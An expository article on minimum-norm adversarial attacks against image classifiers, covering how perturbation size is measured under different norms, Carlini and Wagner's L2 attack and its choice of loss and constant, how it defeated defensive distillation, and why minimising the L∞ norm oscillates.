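# How the smallest adversarial perturbations are found under different norms

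## The problem of finding the smallest change that fools a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard case is image classification, where a faint pattern added to a photograph that the model labels correctly makes the model give it another label, although a person sees no difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this effect for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a large image classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is close to the smallest change an image file can hold.

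A minimum-norm attack is an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an input that fools a classifier. Researchers use these attacks mostly to measure robustness, since a model is more robust when fooling it takes a larger change. Which change is smallest depends on how one measures size. Four measures are common, and a search method that works well under one can fail under another.

### Stating the problem

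The input x is a list of d numbers. For an image, these are pixel intensities, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, and the adversarial example is the sum x + δ. Every entry of that sum must also lie between 0 and 1 to be a valid pixel intensity, a requirement called the box constraint.

A classifier computes one raw score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. (A further step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities without changing their order.) The logit margin is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive while the model is right and negative once the model is wrong, so it tells an attack both whether it has succeeded and how far it still has to go. With f for the logits, the problem reads:

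minimise ‖δ‖
subject to f_y(x + δ) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x + δ) < 0
and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

If the model already gets x wrong, the answer is zero.

This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong class will do. A targeted attack must reach one class that the attacker chose beforehand. The untargeted minimum is the smallest of the targeted minima, so a slow but careful way to find it is to attack every wrong class in turn and keep the closest result. Carlini and Wagner regard a single untargeted run as a quicker and often less accurate substitute. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by aiming some runs at one of the nine most likely wrong classes but counting any misclassification found on the way.

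The attacks also assume white-box access: the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, which give the rate at which each logit changes with each input entry. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend the white-box assumption with the principle from cryptography that nobody should count on keeping the design of a defence secret.

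### Four ways to measure a change

The L0 norm counts the entries that changed. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change. (L0 is a norm only by courtesy, since doubling δ leaves the count where it was.) On a greyscale image of nine pixels, three quite different perturbations can have the same L1 norm:

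| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine pixels by 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Three pixels by 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.3 |
| One pixel by 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The even tint in the first row has the smallest L∞ norm, and the single glaring pixel in the last row has the smallest L0 norm. Minimising L2 also favours spreading the change out, but less strongly than minimising L∞.

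CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 entries. The usual limits on perturbations of these images, which Scionis and colleagues also use, are 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞. An L1 budget of 12 is enough to change twelve entries from zero to full intensity, or every entry by about one brightness level out of 255. An L2 budget of 0.5 is enough to change one entry by half its range, or every entry by a little over two levels. The L∞ budget allows all 3,072 entries to change by eight levels at once. That change has an L2 length of about 1.7, far over the L2 budget, while changing one entry by half its range is about sixteen times the L∞ limit. The L2 and L∞ budgets each allow changes that the other excludes, so robustness under one does not imply robustness under the other.

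In colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, whereas counting each value separately can give up to three changes per pixel. All four norms only approximate what people perceive. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019), for example, shows an invisible perturbation with a larger norm than a competing attack's.

### A linear classifier, worked by hand

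For a linear classifier the problem has an exact answer. Take an image of two pixels and a margin of the form 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, and suppose the margin at the input is 1. To change the answer, a perturbation has to make 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ equal −1. (At exactly −1 the classes tie, and a hair more settles the matter. For this reason Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, multiply their final perturbation by 1.02.)

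Under L2, the best direction is opposite the weight vector (3, 4). This vector has length 5, so a step of length s lowers the margin by 5s, and a step of 0.2 removes the margin of 1. L∞ measures only the largest change, so both pixels can move by s. This lowers the margin by 3s + 4s = 7s, which gives s = 1/7. L1 adds the changes together, and a unit of change lowers the margin by 3 in the first pixel and by 4 in the second. The smallest L1 perturbation therefore changes only the second pixel, by 0.25. Under L0, which counts changed pixels, changing one is enough.

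| Norm of δ | Norm of the weights | Smallest change | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | L2: 5 | 1/5 = 0.2 | (−0.12, −0.16) |
| L∞ | L1: 7 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | (−1/7, −1/7) |
| L1 | L∞: 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | (0, −0.25) |
| L0 | – | 1 entry | (0, −0.25) or (−1/3, 0) |

The first three rows follow one rule: the smallest change is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. The dual norm is the one that measures weights, or gradients, when some other norm measures perturbations. L1 and L∞ are each other's dual, and L2 is its own. The rule comes from Hölder's inequality, which says that for any weights w and perturbation δ

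|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

A perturbation δ that just reaches the boundary has |w·δ| equal to the margin. Dividing by ‖w‖_q gives ‖δ‖_p ≥ margin / ‖w‖_q, so no smaller perturbation can reach the boundary. The table shows a perturbation of exactly this minimum size for each norm: a step along the weights for L2, a step of equal size in every entry for L∞, and a step in the entry with the largest weight for L1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the rule for general p, with q = p/(p − 1).

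Suppose a linear classifier's input has n entries and every weight has size m. The distance to the boundary is then margin/m in L1, margin/(m√n) in L2 and margin/(mn) in L∞. With thousands of entries, the L∞ distance becomes very small, even though no single entry matters much. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to this effect. It argues that many tiny changes to the input add up to one large change in the output, and that deep networks are linear enough to have the same weakness. In one demonstration, a logistic regression distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of its weight raised the error to 99%.

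Even in the linear case, the box constraint can rule out the perturbation given by the formula. If the two pixels in the example have values of 0.3 and 0.1, neither can decrease enough to change the classification alone, so the L0 minimum rises from one to two. The second pixel can drop by at most 0.1, which removes 0.4 of the margin, so the first must drop by 0.2 to remove the remaining 0.6. The perturbation (−0.2, −0.1) is now optimal in all four norms.

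The other complication is the number of classes, because each wrong class has its own boundary with the correct one. The nearest boundary need not belong to the class with the second-highest score, since a class with a larger margin can have a closer boundary if its weights are also larger. Which boundary is nearest also depends on the norm. If the example had a second wrong class, also with margin 1 but with weights (5, 0), its boundary would lie at distance 0.2 in every norm except L0. That boundary would be nearer than the first class's under L1 (0.2 against 0.25), farther under L∞ (0.2 against 0.143), and equally far under L2.

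### Why deep networks have no such formula

In a deep network the margin is a curved function of the input, but an attack can still estimate the distance to the boundary. It computes the margin's gradient at the current point, treats the gradient as the weights of a linear classifier, and divides the margin by the gradient's dual norm. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) uses this estimate to set the size of its attack's early steps. The estimate is exact only if the gradient stays the same all the way to the boundary.

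A more serious difficulty is that the misclassification constraint is non-convex. The inputs that the model gets wrong do not form a single region with a simple boundary. A search can therefore stop at a boundary point where every small move either lengthens the perturbation or restores the correct label, even though a closer adversarial example exists in another direction. The linear problem with many classes is also non-convex, but it can be solved by checking each flat boundary and taking the nearest.

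Rectified linear units (ReLUs) output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A network built from them is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off units, but 300 units can have as many as 2^300 patterns, each with its own flat pieces of boundary, which is too many to check one by one. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, review the proof that finding the smallest change exactly is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it in a time that stays manageable as networks grow. Reluplex, an exact solver, could take a few hours on a single input to a network with 300 hidden units and only five input entries. Weng and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an approximate answer within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true L1 minimum, where n is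 the number of neurons. This factor is about nine for 10,000 neurons.

These are worst-case results, so attacks may still do well on the networks people actually train. The distance from x to any adversarial example is an upper bound on the true minimum, so a successful attack provides one. A failed attack does not prove that the model is robust, because the search may have been poor. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no adversarial example exists within a certain radius of x. On small networks where Reluplex could compute the exact minimum, the radii that Weng and colleagues certified were between a third and a half of that minimum.

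### A penalty or a limit

The perturbation must be small and must also make the classifier give a wrong answer, and these two goals conflict. Standard gradient methods handle one objective at a time, so an attack has to combine the two. It can optimize a weighted sum of them, or it can limit the perturbation's size and search only for a wrong answer within that limit.

Szegedy and colleagues took the first route in 2013. Their attack picks a target class and minimises

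c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ),

where the loss is small when the model assigns the target class, and c is the penalty weight. (Carlini and Wagner, restating the method, use the squared L2 norm.) The optimiser is L-BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the function's curvature from past gradients and can keep every pixel inside its box. Around this runs an outer search over c.

The two-pixel example shows why the outer search over c, the weight on the perturbation's size, is needed. Here the norm is squared L2 and the loss is the usual cross-entropy, which for two classes is log(1 + e^margin). With c = 1, the size term hardly matters, and the minimiser has length 0.485. This fools the model but is more than twice as long as necessary. With c = 20, the size term dominates, and the minimiser has length 0.081, too short to reach the boundary. With c = 6.25, it lands on the boundary at 0.2, the true minimum.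 Because the right c isn't known in advance, an attack has to try a value, solve the whole optimisation, check whether the model errs, and adjust c. The goal is to find the largest c that still produces an error. Szegedy and colleagues wrote of the minimum c instead, an odd slip, and Carlini and Wagner described it more clearly as the c that gives the closest adversarial example.

The method finds the exact minimum for convex losses but only an approximation for neural networks. It is also slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it took more than 50 seconds per image on a CIFAR-10 network. The right c differs from image to image, so the outer search has to restart for each one. Carlini and Wagner's attacks keep the penalty structure but change the loss.

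The second approach uses a radius ε instead of c. The attack lowers the margin as far as it can while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Whenever a step leaves this ball, a projection moves the perturbation back to the nearest allowed point. If the model errs, the next attempt uses a smaller ε, and if it does not, a larger one. In the two-pixel example, an L2 radius of 0.1 leaves the margin at 0.5, a radius of 0.3 lowers it to −0.5, and the midpoint, 0.2, reaches the boundary exactly. ε is easier to interpret than c because it measures distortion in meaningful units, while c weights two quantities with no natural relation. However, the attack needs a projection for each norm and a schedule for changing ε. Running a complete attack at every radius is wasteful, and much of the later work consists of ways to change ε during the search.

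### What the minimum adds to an evaluation

A fixed-budget attack searches within a radius set in advance and tests only whether any perturbation of that size or smaller causes an error. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides gradient-based attacks into fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. Fixed-budget attacks are well suited to testing a defender's specific claim, for instance that a model withstands every L2 perturbation up to 1.5. The result is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly at that budget.

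A single run of a minimum-norm attack gives the model's accuracy under attack at every perturbation budget. Suppose the model misclassifies one of five test inputs without any perturbation, and the attack finds distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 for the other four. Accuracy is then 80% with no perturbation, 60% at a budget of 0.3, 40% at 0.5 and zero from 1.1 onwards. The robustness-perturbation curve plots the share of inputs whose distance exceeds ε for each budget ε. To draw the same curve with a fixed-budget attack, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had to run a binary search over ε to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds.

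The whole curve is useful because the curves of different models can cross. One model may hold up better against small perturbations and another against larger ones, so a ranking at a single budget depends on the choice of budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models at a range of L2 budgets and found that 17 of them moved by at least five places. Their curves, like all curves measured with attacks, can overestimate robustness. Each distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the minimum distance, so the true curve lies on or below the measured one, and a better search can only lower the measured curve.

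A mean distance summarizes the curve in one number, but it can make a weaker attack look better. An attack that fails on an input returns no perturbation to measure, so *Smooth Adversarial Examples* averages only over successes. Suppose we run two attacks on the four inputs above that the model initially classifies correctly. The first finds distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, for a mean of 0.6 and a success rate of 100%. The second finds distances of 0.25 and 0.45 but fails on the two harder inputs, for a mean of 0.35. The second attack has the lower mean even though it did worse on every input, and only its 50% success rate shows that it is weaker.

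Success rate alone is no better a guide, because any attack with no limit on size should reach 100%, if necessary by turning the image into a picture of something else. Carlini and colleagues note that an L∞ change of 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so that no classifier can do better than guess. For unbounded attacks, they recommend reporting the mean or median distance. The median is the budget at which half the attacks succeed, but Cinà and colleagues object that it doesn't show whether the other half ever succeed. The curve avoids both problems if each failure counts as an infinite distance. An attack that misses some inputs then produces a curve that levels off above zero, however large the budget.

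## Trading distance against misclassification in the L2 norm

For several years, the usual way to find a small L2 perturbation was the attack that Carlini and Wagner presented in 2017. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) still rated it the most effective white-box attack for that norm in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, where they proposed a faster one. Carlini and Wagner's attack is a penalty method, like that of Szegedy and colleagues, but it uses a different loss and a different way of keeping pixels in range. Carlini and Wagner tested both choices against the alternatives.

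### The objective

For a target class t, the attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( max_{j≠t} f_j(x′) − f_t(x′), 0 ).

The difference inside g is a logit margin, this time between the target class and the other class with the highest logit. Once the target has the highest logit of all, the outer maximum keeps the loss at zero. An untargeted attack uses the correct class's margin instead.

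The penalty weight c now multiplies the loss, whereas Szegedy and colleagues applied it to the distance. A small c therefore favours small perturbations, and the attack needs the smallest c that still produces a misclassification.

In the two-pixel example, with margin 1 and weights (3, 4), a step of length s against the weights lowers the margin by 5s. The objective along that direction is s² + c·max(1 − 5s, 0). With c = 0.04, its minimum is at s = 0.1, where half the margin remains and the attack fails. With c = 0.08, the minimum moves to s = 0.2, which is on the boundary. It stays there for every larger c, because past the boundary the second term is zero and a longer step only increases s². With cross-entropy, only one value of c put the minimum on the boundary.

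Squared L2 distance works well with gradient descent. Its derivative with respect to entry i is 2δ_i, so it pulls each entry towards zero in proportion to its size. For δ = (0.4, 0.1), the pulls are 0.8 and 0.2, and they shrink smoothly to zero as the entries do. Minimizing the plain L2 norm would give the same nearest adversarial example, but its gradient has length one however short δ is, and is undefined at δ = 0, where the search usually starts. The L∞ norm gives a gradient to only one entry at a time and the L0 norm has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner built separate procedures for those two.

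### Keeping pixels in range

Unlike L-BFGS, most optimisers cannot enforce pixel limits. Carlini and Wagner's way round this is a change of variables. The attack searches over a new list of numbers w and computes the image from it:

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1).

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid image. Setting w to 0 gives mid-grey, and setting it to 2 gives 0.982, close to white. The drawback is that pixels respond less to w near the ends of their range. A small change in w moves a mid-grey pixel by 50% of that change, but a pixel at 0.982 by only 3.5%. A pure white pixel would need an infinite w, so the code that Carlini (2016) released as *l2_attack.py* first shrinks the image's range slightly.

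Projected gradient descent keeps pixels in the valid range by taking an ordinary gradient step and then clipping any pixel that has left the range. This can interfere with optimisers that use momentum, because they carry part of each step into the next without accounting for the clipping in between. Another method clips the image only inside the loss, leaving the underlying variables unclipped. If a pixel drifts far above 1, its derivative is then zero, so the gradient doesn't show that lowering it might help.

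Once the limits are removed, any gradient method will work. Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, which adapts the step size of each entry to the recent size of its gradients. All three found equally good perturbations, but Adam was much faster.

### Seven losses compared

Any function that is at most zero exactly when the attack succeeds could replace g. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates, combining each with the three ways of handling pixel limits. They ran each combination on 1,000 instances from MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 20 search steps over c and 10,000 Adam iterations per step. The ranking was the same on CIFAR-10.

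The results below are for the average case, where the target class is picked at random from the nine wrong ones. Each cell gives the mean L2 distortion of the successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

| Loss | Change of variables | Clipping inside the loss | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| Margin between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
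| The same, smoothed | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| Target probability's shortfall from 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Logarithm of a probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| Logit margin | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| The same, smoothed | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The margin between probabilities has the lowest mean in the first column only because it fails on more than half the instances, presumably the harder ones. Among the losses that always succeed, cross-entropy is the worst, with perturbations about 25% longer than the logit margin's. The factor of three that Carlini and Wagner report between the best and worst losses fits the losses on probabilities better than it fits cross-entropy. The change of variables matters less than the loss. With the logit margin, clipping after each step did slightly better than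 the change of variables, at 3.41 against 3.47, and the two were nearly equal on the easiest targets.

Their explanation for the failures starts with the straight line between an image and its adversarial example. The target's logit rises roughly linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both collections. The softmax turns a linear rise in the logit into an S-shaped rise in the probability, which is almost flat at first and steep near the boundary.

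With two classes and a logit margin of 14 left to overcome, lowering the margin by one unit raises the target's probability by only about one or two parts in a million. The slope of the probability is a thousand times greater at a margin of 7 and reaches a quarter at the boundary, while the slope of the logit margin is 1 throughout.

A fixed c has to work across this whole range. Carlini and Wagner argue that a short step lowers the objective only if c times the drop in the loss exceeds the length of the step, so c has to be larger than one over the slope. They measured an average slope of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image, which requires a c of about a million. At the closest adversarial example the average slope was ½, so a c of about 2 would be enough. When they allowed constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average c for the loss on the target's probability was indeed 10⁶. Near the boundary, a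 constant that large makes the loss term far outweigh the distance term.

(Strictly, the condition on c holds for the plain norm. Squared distance has no slope at δ = 0, so the first step always pays, but the search then stalls after a distance of about half of c times the slope. With c = 1 and a slope of 2⁻²⁰, it would stop less than a millionth of a unit from the image.)

The argument fits cross-entropy only in part. An untargeted attack that lowers the logarithm of the correct class's probability starts with a tiny gradient, since that probability is close to 1. Rony and colleagues likewise note that the cross-entropy starts very low and then grows by several orders of magnitude, which makes it hard to choose a step size. But an attack that raises the logarithm of the target's probability has a sizeable gradient from the start, because the logarithm cancels the softmax's flattening. One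 of the seven losses is of this kind, and it did nearly as well as the logit margin. The published formulas for the two logarithmic losses contain errors (one takes the logarithm of a negative number), so it is hard to be sure exactly which loss produced the cross-entropy row.

Cross-entropy has another fault, unrelated to gradients near the image. It keeps rewarding the attack after the model has misclassified the image, so the attack moves the image farther than necessary.

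Cross-entropy can also rank a failed attack above a successful one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with ten classes. One candidate image gets probability 0.11 for the correct class, 0.09 for one other and 0.10 for each of the rest. The model is unsure but still right, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. A second candidate gets 0.49 for the correct class and 0.51 for a wrong one, so the attack succeeds, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore keeps the first image. The margin is positive for the first image and negative for the second, so it ranks them correctly.

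The logit margin has stayed in use longer than the attack it came with. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) uses it in a fixed-budget attack on a system that pools the outputs of several models, because it produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy in that setting. However, it is no longer the best loss available. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) traces part of cross-entropy's weakness to rounding errors. Yu's rescaled cross-entropy beat both the ordinary version and Carlini and Wagner's loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

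### Finding the right c

With a well-behaved loss a single c can serve for the whole path, but it still has to be the right one for the image. For a linear classifier it follows from a balance of forces. At the boundary, the distance term pulls back with a force of twice the distance, or 2·margin/‖w‖₂, where w stands for the classifier's weights. The loss pushes outwards with a force of c‖w‖₂. The smallest c that works is therefore

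c = 2 · margin / ‖w‖₂²,

which gives 2/25 = 0.08 in the two-pixel example. An image with the same margin but a gradient ten times smaller needs a c a hundred times larger.

Real networks show this kind of spread. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, a factor of about 65,000. Networks trained with adversarial examples often needed a larger c than ordinary networks.

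If c is too large, the early steps move in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest, regardless of distance. In a linear model this does little harm, because the fastest direction also leads to the nearest boundary point. In a deep network, that direction can lead to a distant part of the boundary, where the search settles. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that attacks using the logit margin rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 they always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger.

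They therefore look for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases this gave a perturbation within 5% of the shortest one the same attack found with any c, and in 98% of cases within 30%. These figures show that the rule for choosing c is sound, but they don't measure how far the attack's results are from the true minimum.

Carlini's code starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies by ten until an attack succeeds. From then on it tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. If the threshold is 0.08, as in the two-pixel example, the nine rounds go as follows:

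| Round | c | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | fails |
| 2 | 0.01 | fails |
| 3 | 0.1 | succeeds |
| 4 | 0.055 | fails |
| 5 | 0.0775 | fails |
| 6 | 0.0888 | succeeds |
| 7 | 0.0831 | succeeds |
| 8 | 0.0803 | succeeds |
| 9 | 0.0789 | fails |

Every round allows up to 10,000 iterations, and the code saves the shortest perturbation that has fooled the model in any iteration of any round. The last iteration may well fail to fool the model, because the search hovers around the decision boundary as the loss pushes the image across and the distance term pulls it back.

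### Random starts, confidence and rounding

The attack can settle at a boundary point that is not the nearest. To lower this risk, Carlini and Wagner suggest running it from several random points around the image, each no farther away than the closest adversarial example found so far. This multiplies the running time. Carlini's code omits the random points and starts each round from the original image.

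The full loss also contains a confidence parameter, κ. It replaces the zero in the outer maximum with −κ, so the loss keeps falling until the target class's score exceeds the highest other score by κ. Setting κ to zero gives the smallest perturbation. In the two-pixel example, κ = 1 would double the distance from 0.2 to 0.4.

The longer perturbations are useful for attacking a model the attacker cannot inspect, since other models often misclassify an adversarial example made for one model. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, attacked one and tested the resulting examples on the other. The success rate rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at κ = 20.

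Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but the optimiser treats pixels as continuous. Rounding its result can undo a perturbation that only just crosses the boundary. Earlier researchers mostly ignored this problem, which hardly matters when each pixel changes by 10%, but Carlini and Wagner's changes were often small enough for it to matter. When rounding spoiled an attack, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time, and they measured their success rates on the rounded images.

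### How much closer than DeepFool

The main rival in the L2 norm was DeepFool, which repeatedly steps to the boundary of a linear approximation of the network. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner reported a mean distortion of 0.17 for their attack and 0.85 for DeepFool. On MNIST the figures were 1.36 and 2.11, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 0.32 and 0.91. (These distances don't belong beside the ones in the comparison of losses. The same attack averages 3.47 there and 1.76 here for random targets on MNIST, so the two experiments probably used different pixel scales.)

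The fivefold gap on CIFAR-10 is partly due to an uneven comparison. DeepFool is untargeted and ran once per image, while the 0.17 is a best case because Carlini and Wagner attacked all nine wrong classes and kept the result for the easiest one.

It also did not reappear when Rony and colleagues repeated the comparison with untargeted attacks and another implementation of DeepFool. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same design, they measured 0.154 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.180 for DeepFool. On ImageNet, DeepFool's perturbations were smaller, at 0.38 against 0.47, though it failed on 1.5% of the images.

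The advantage was much clearer on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, where the means were 0.69 and 1.49 and DeepFool failed on 4.4% of the images. This network is the more relevant test for measuring defences.

### Defensive distillation

The attack became known for breaking a defence. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) had proposed a way to train networks that seemed to stop adversarial examples almost completely. The method divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax, and a high temperature makes the probabilities more even.

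The defender trains one network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it assigns to the training images. The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and runs it at temperature 1 when classifying new images. Papernot and colleagues found that this cut the success rate of a greedy pixel-changing attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They attributed the drop to a smoother model, whose gradients had shrunk by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

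Defensive distillation shrank the gradients but hardly moved the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. The average sum of the logits' absolute values was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

At temperature 1, the softmax no longer divides these large logits. A margin of 8 becomes 800, and the wrong class's probability falls to around e⁻⁸⁰⁰. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both the probability and its gradient to zero. Attacks that work from probabilities then have no gradient to follow, which is why both the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues and DeepFool failed.

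The logit margin never passes through the softmax, so it avoids the rounding. The change of scale does not matter either. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes the objective in the same way as multiplying c by 100, so the search over c finds a value 100 times smaller. Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS also worked again once they gave it the logit margin or divided the logits by the temperature before applying the softmax.

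Their own L2 attack succeeded on every image. For random targets, the mean distortion was as follows:

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, but they understate the effect on CIFAR-10 as "slightly worse" when the distance nearly doubled. Still, a distance of 0.60 is a small change to an image, and distillation, which had seemed to block about 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10, now blocked none.

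Another experiment on MNIST varied the temperature from 1 to 100. Papernot and colleagues had seen their attack's success rate fall from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. With the new attack, the mean distance to an adversarial example was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05), so raising the temperature had weakened the old attack without making the network more robust.

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign. It still failed on distilled networks after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature. Vanishing gradients therefore do not fully explain the failure, and Carlini and Wagner could not say what else caused it.

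They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by finding adversarial examples for an ordinary network and testing them on a distilled one. Nearly all of the examples fooled the distilled network, but only at κ = 40, twice the confidence needed for an undefended network.

Papernot and McDaniel, two of the defence's inventors, acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could now evade distillation. They attributed this to gradient masking, in which a defence destroys the gradients that attacks rely on without reducing the model's errors. Their revised version added a class for suspicious inputs. On MNIST it resisted many attacks, but one modelled on Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded at certain confidence settings.

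### The cost

Carlini and Wagner reported that their L2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image. Nine rounds of 10,000 iterations make 90,000 in total, each requiring one forward and one backward pass through the network. Rony and colleagues used a rule that stops a round early when progress stalls, but still counted about 54,000 gradient computations on MNIST and 21,000 on ImageNet. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took over 35 hours on their graphics card.

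Carlini and Wagner ran all 10,000 iterations for completeness, though they noted that Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. The outer search over c is harder to shorten. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attacks, suggests fixing c to save time. Rony and colleagues tried this with 100 iterations and a c tuned to each dataset. The mean distortion on ImageNet rose from 0.47 to 0.99. On MNIST, with the hardest target class for each image, the success rate dropped from 100% to 32%.

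By 2026, Scionis and colleagues could cap every minimum-norm attack in their evaluation at 1,000 queries, counting forward and backward passes separately, and some attacks needed only 100 or 200. Nine full rounds of Carlini and Wagner's attack would use 180,000 queries. Much of that total comes from starting over, because Carlini's code resets both the perturbation and the optimiser every time it changes the constant c.

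## Why minimising the largest change oscillates, and the shrinking threshold that replaced it

For the L∞ norm, Carlini and Wagner first tried the objective that had worked for L2, with the largest change in place of the squared length:

‖δ‖∞ + c · g(x + δ).

For a linear classifier, the minimum of this objective is at the closest adversarial example whenever c is larger than 1 divided by the L1 norm of the weights. If c is smaller than that, the minimum is at zero perturbation. But Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent gave very poor results, because it soon got stuck moving back and forth between two solutions, neither of them good.

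They describe this failure in words, without a table, so their paper doesn't show how much distortion the oscillation added or how often it happened. But the mechanism is simple enough to check by hand.

### A gradient on one entry only

The L∞ norm depends only on the largest entry of the perturbation. Its slope is 1 in that entry and zero in all the others, even those nearly as large, whereas squared L2 length penalises every entry.

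Suppose one entry is 0.5 and another is slightly smaller. The loss pushes both up, but the norm penalises only the first, so the second can grow without penalty even though it is already large. After one step the second may be the larger, and the norm then penalises it while the first grows again.

A small example shows where this leads. The perturbation has two entries, and the model errs once δ₁ + δ₂ reaches 1. The objective is

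max(δ₁, δ₂) + 0.6 · max(1 − δ₁ − δ₂, 0),

and its minimum is (0.50, 0.50), which is also the closest adversarial example. Gradient descent takes steps of 0.1 times the slope. While the model is still right, the loss adds 0.06 to both entries and the norm takes 0.10 from the larger one. The larger entry therefore falls by 0.04 and the smaller rises by 0.06. Once the model errs, the loss term is flat and the larger entry simply falls by 0.10. In a tie, the norm acts on δ₁.

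| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | Sum | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.560 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.508 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.552 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.560 |
| 7 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.508 |

Step 7 returns to the same point as step 1, so the search will repeat the same six points forever. It reaches the optimum at step 5 but leaves it at the next step, because the norm still has a slope of 1 there.

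Progress towards the optimum is also slow. Between steps 1 and 5, the loss raises each entry by 0.24 in total and the norm lowers it by 0.20, so each entry rises by only 0.04.

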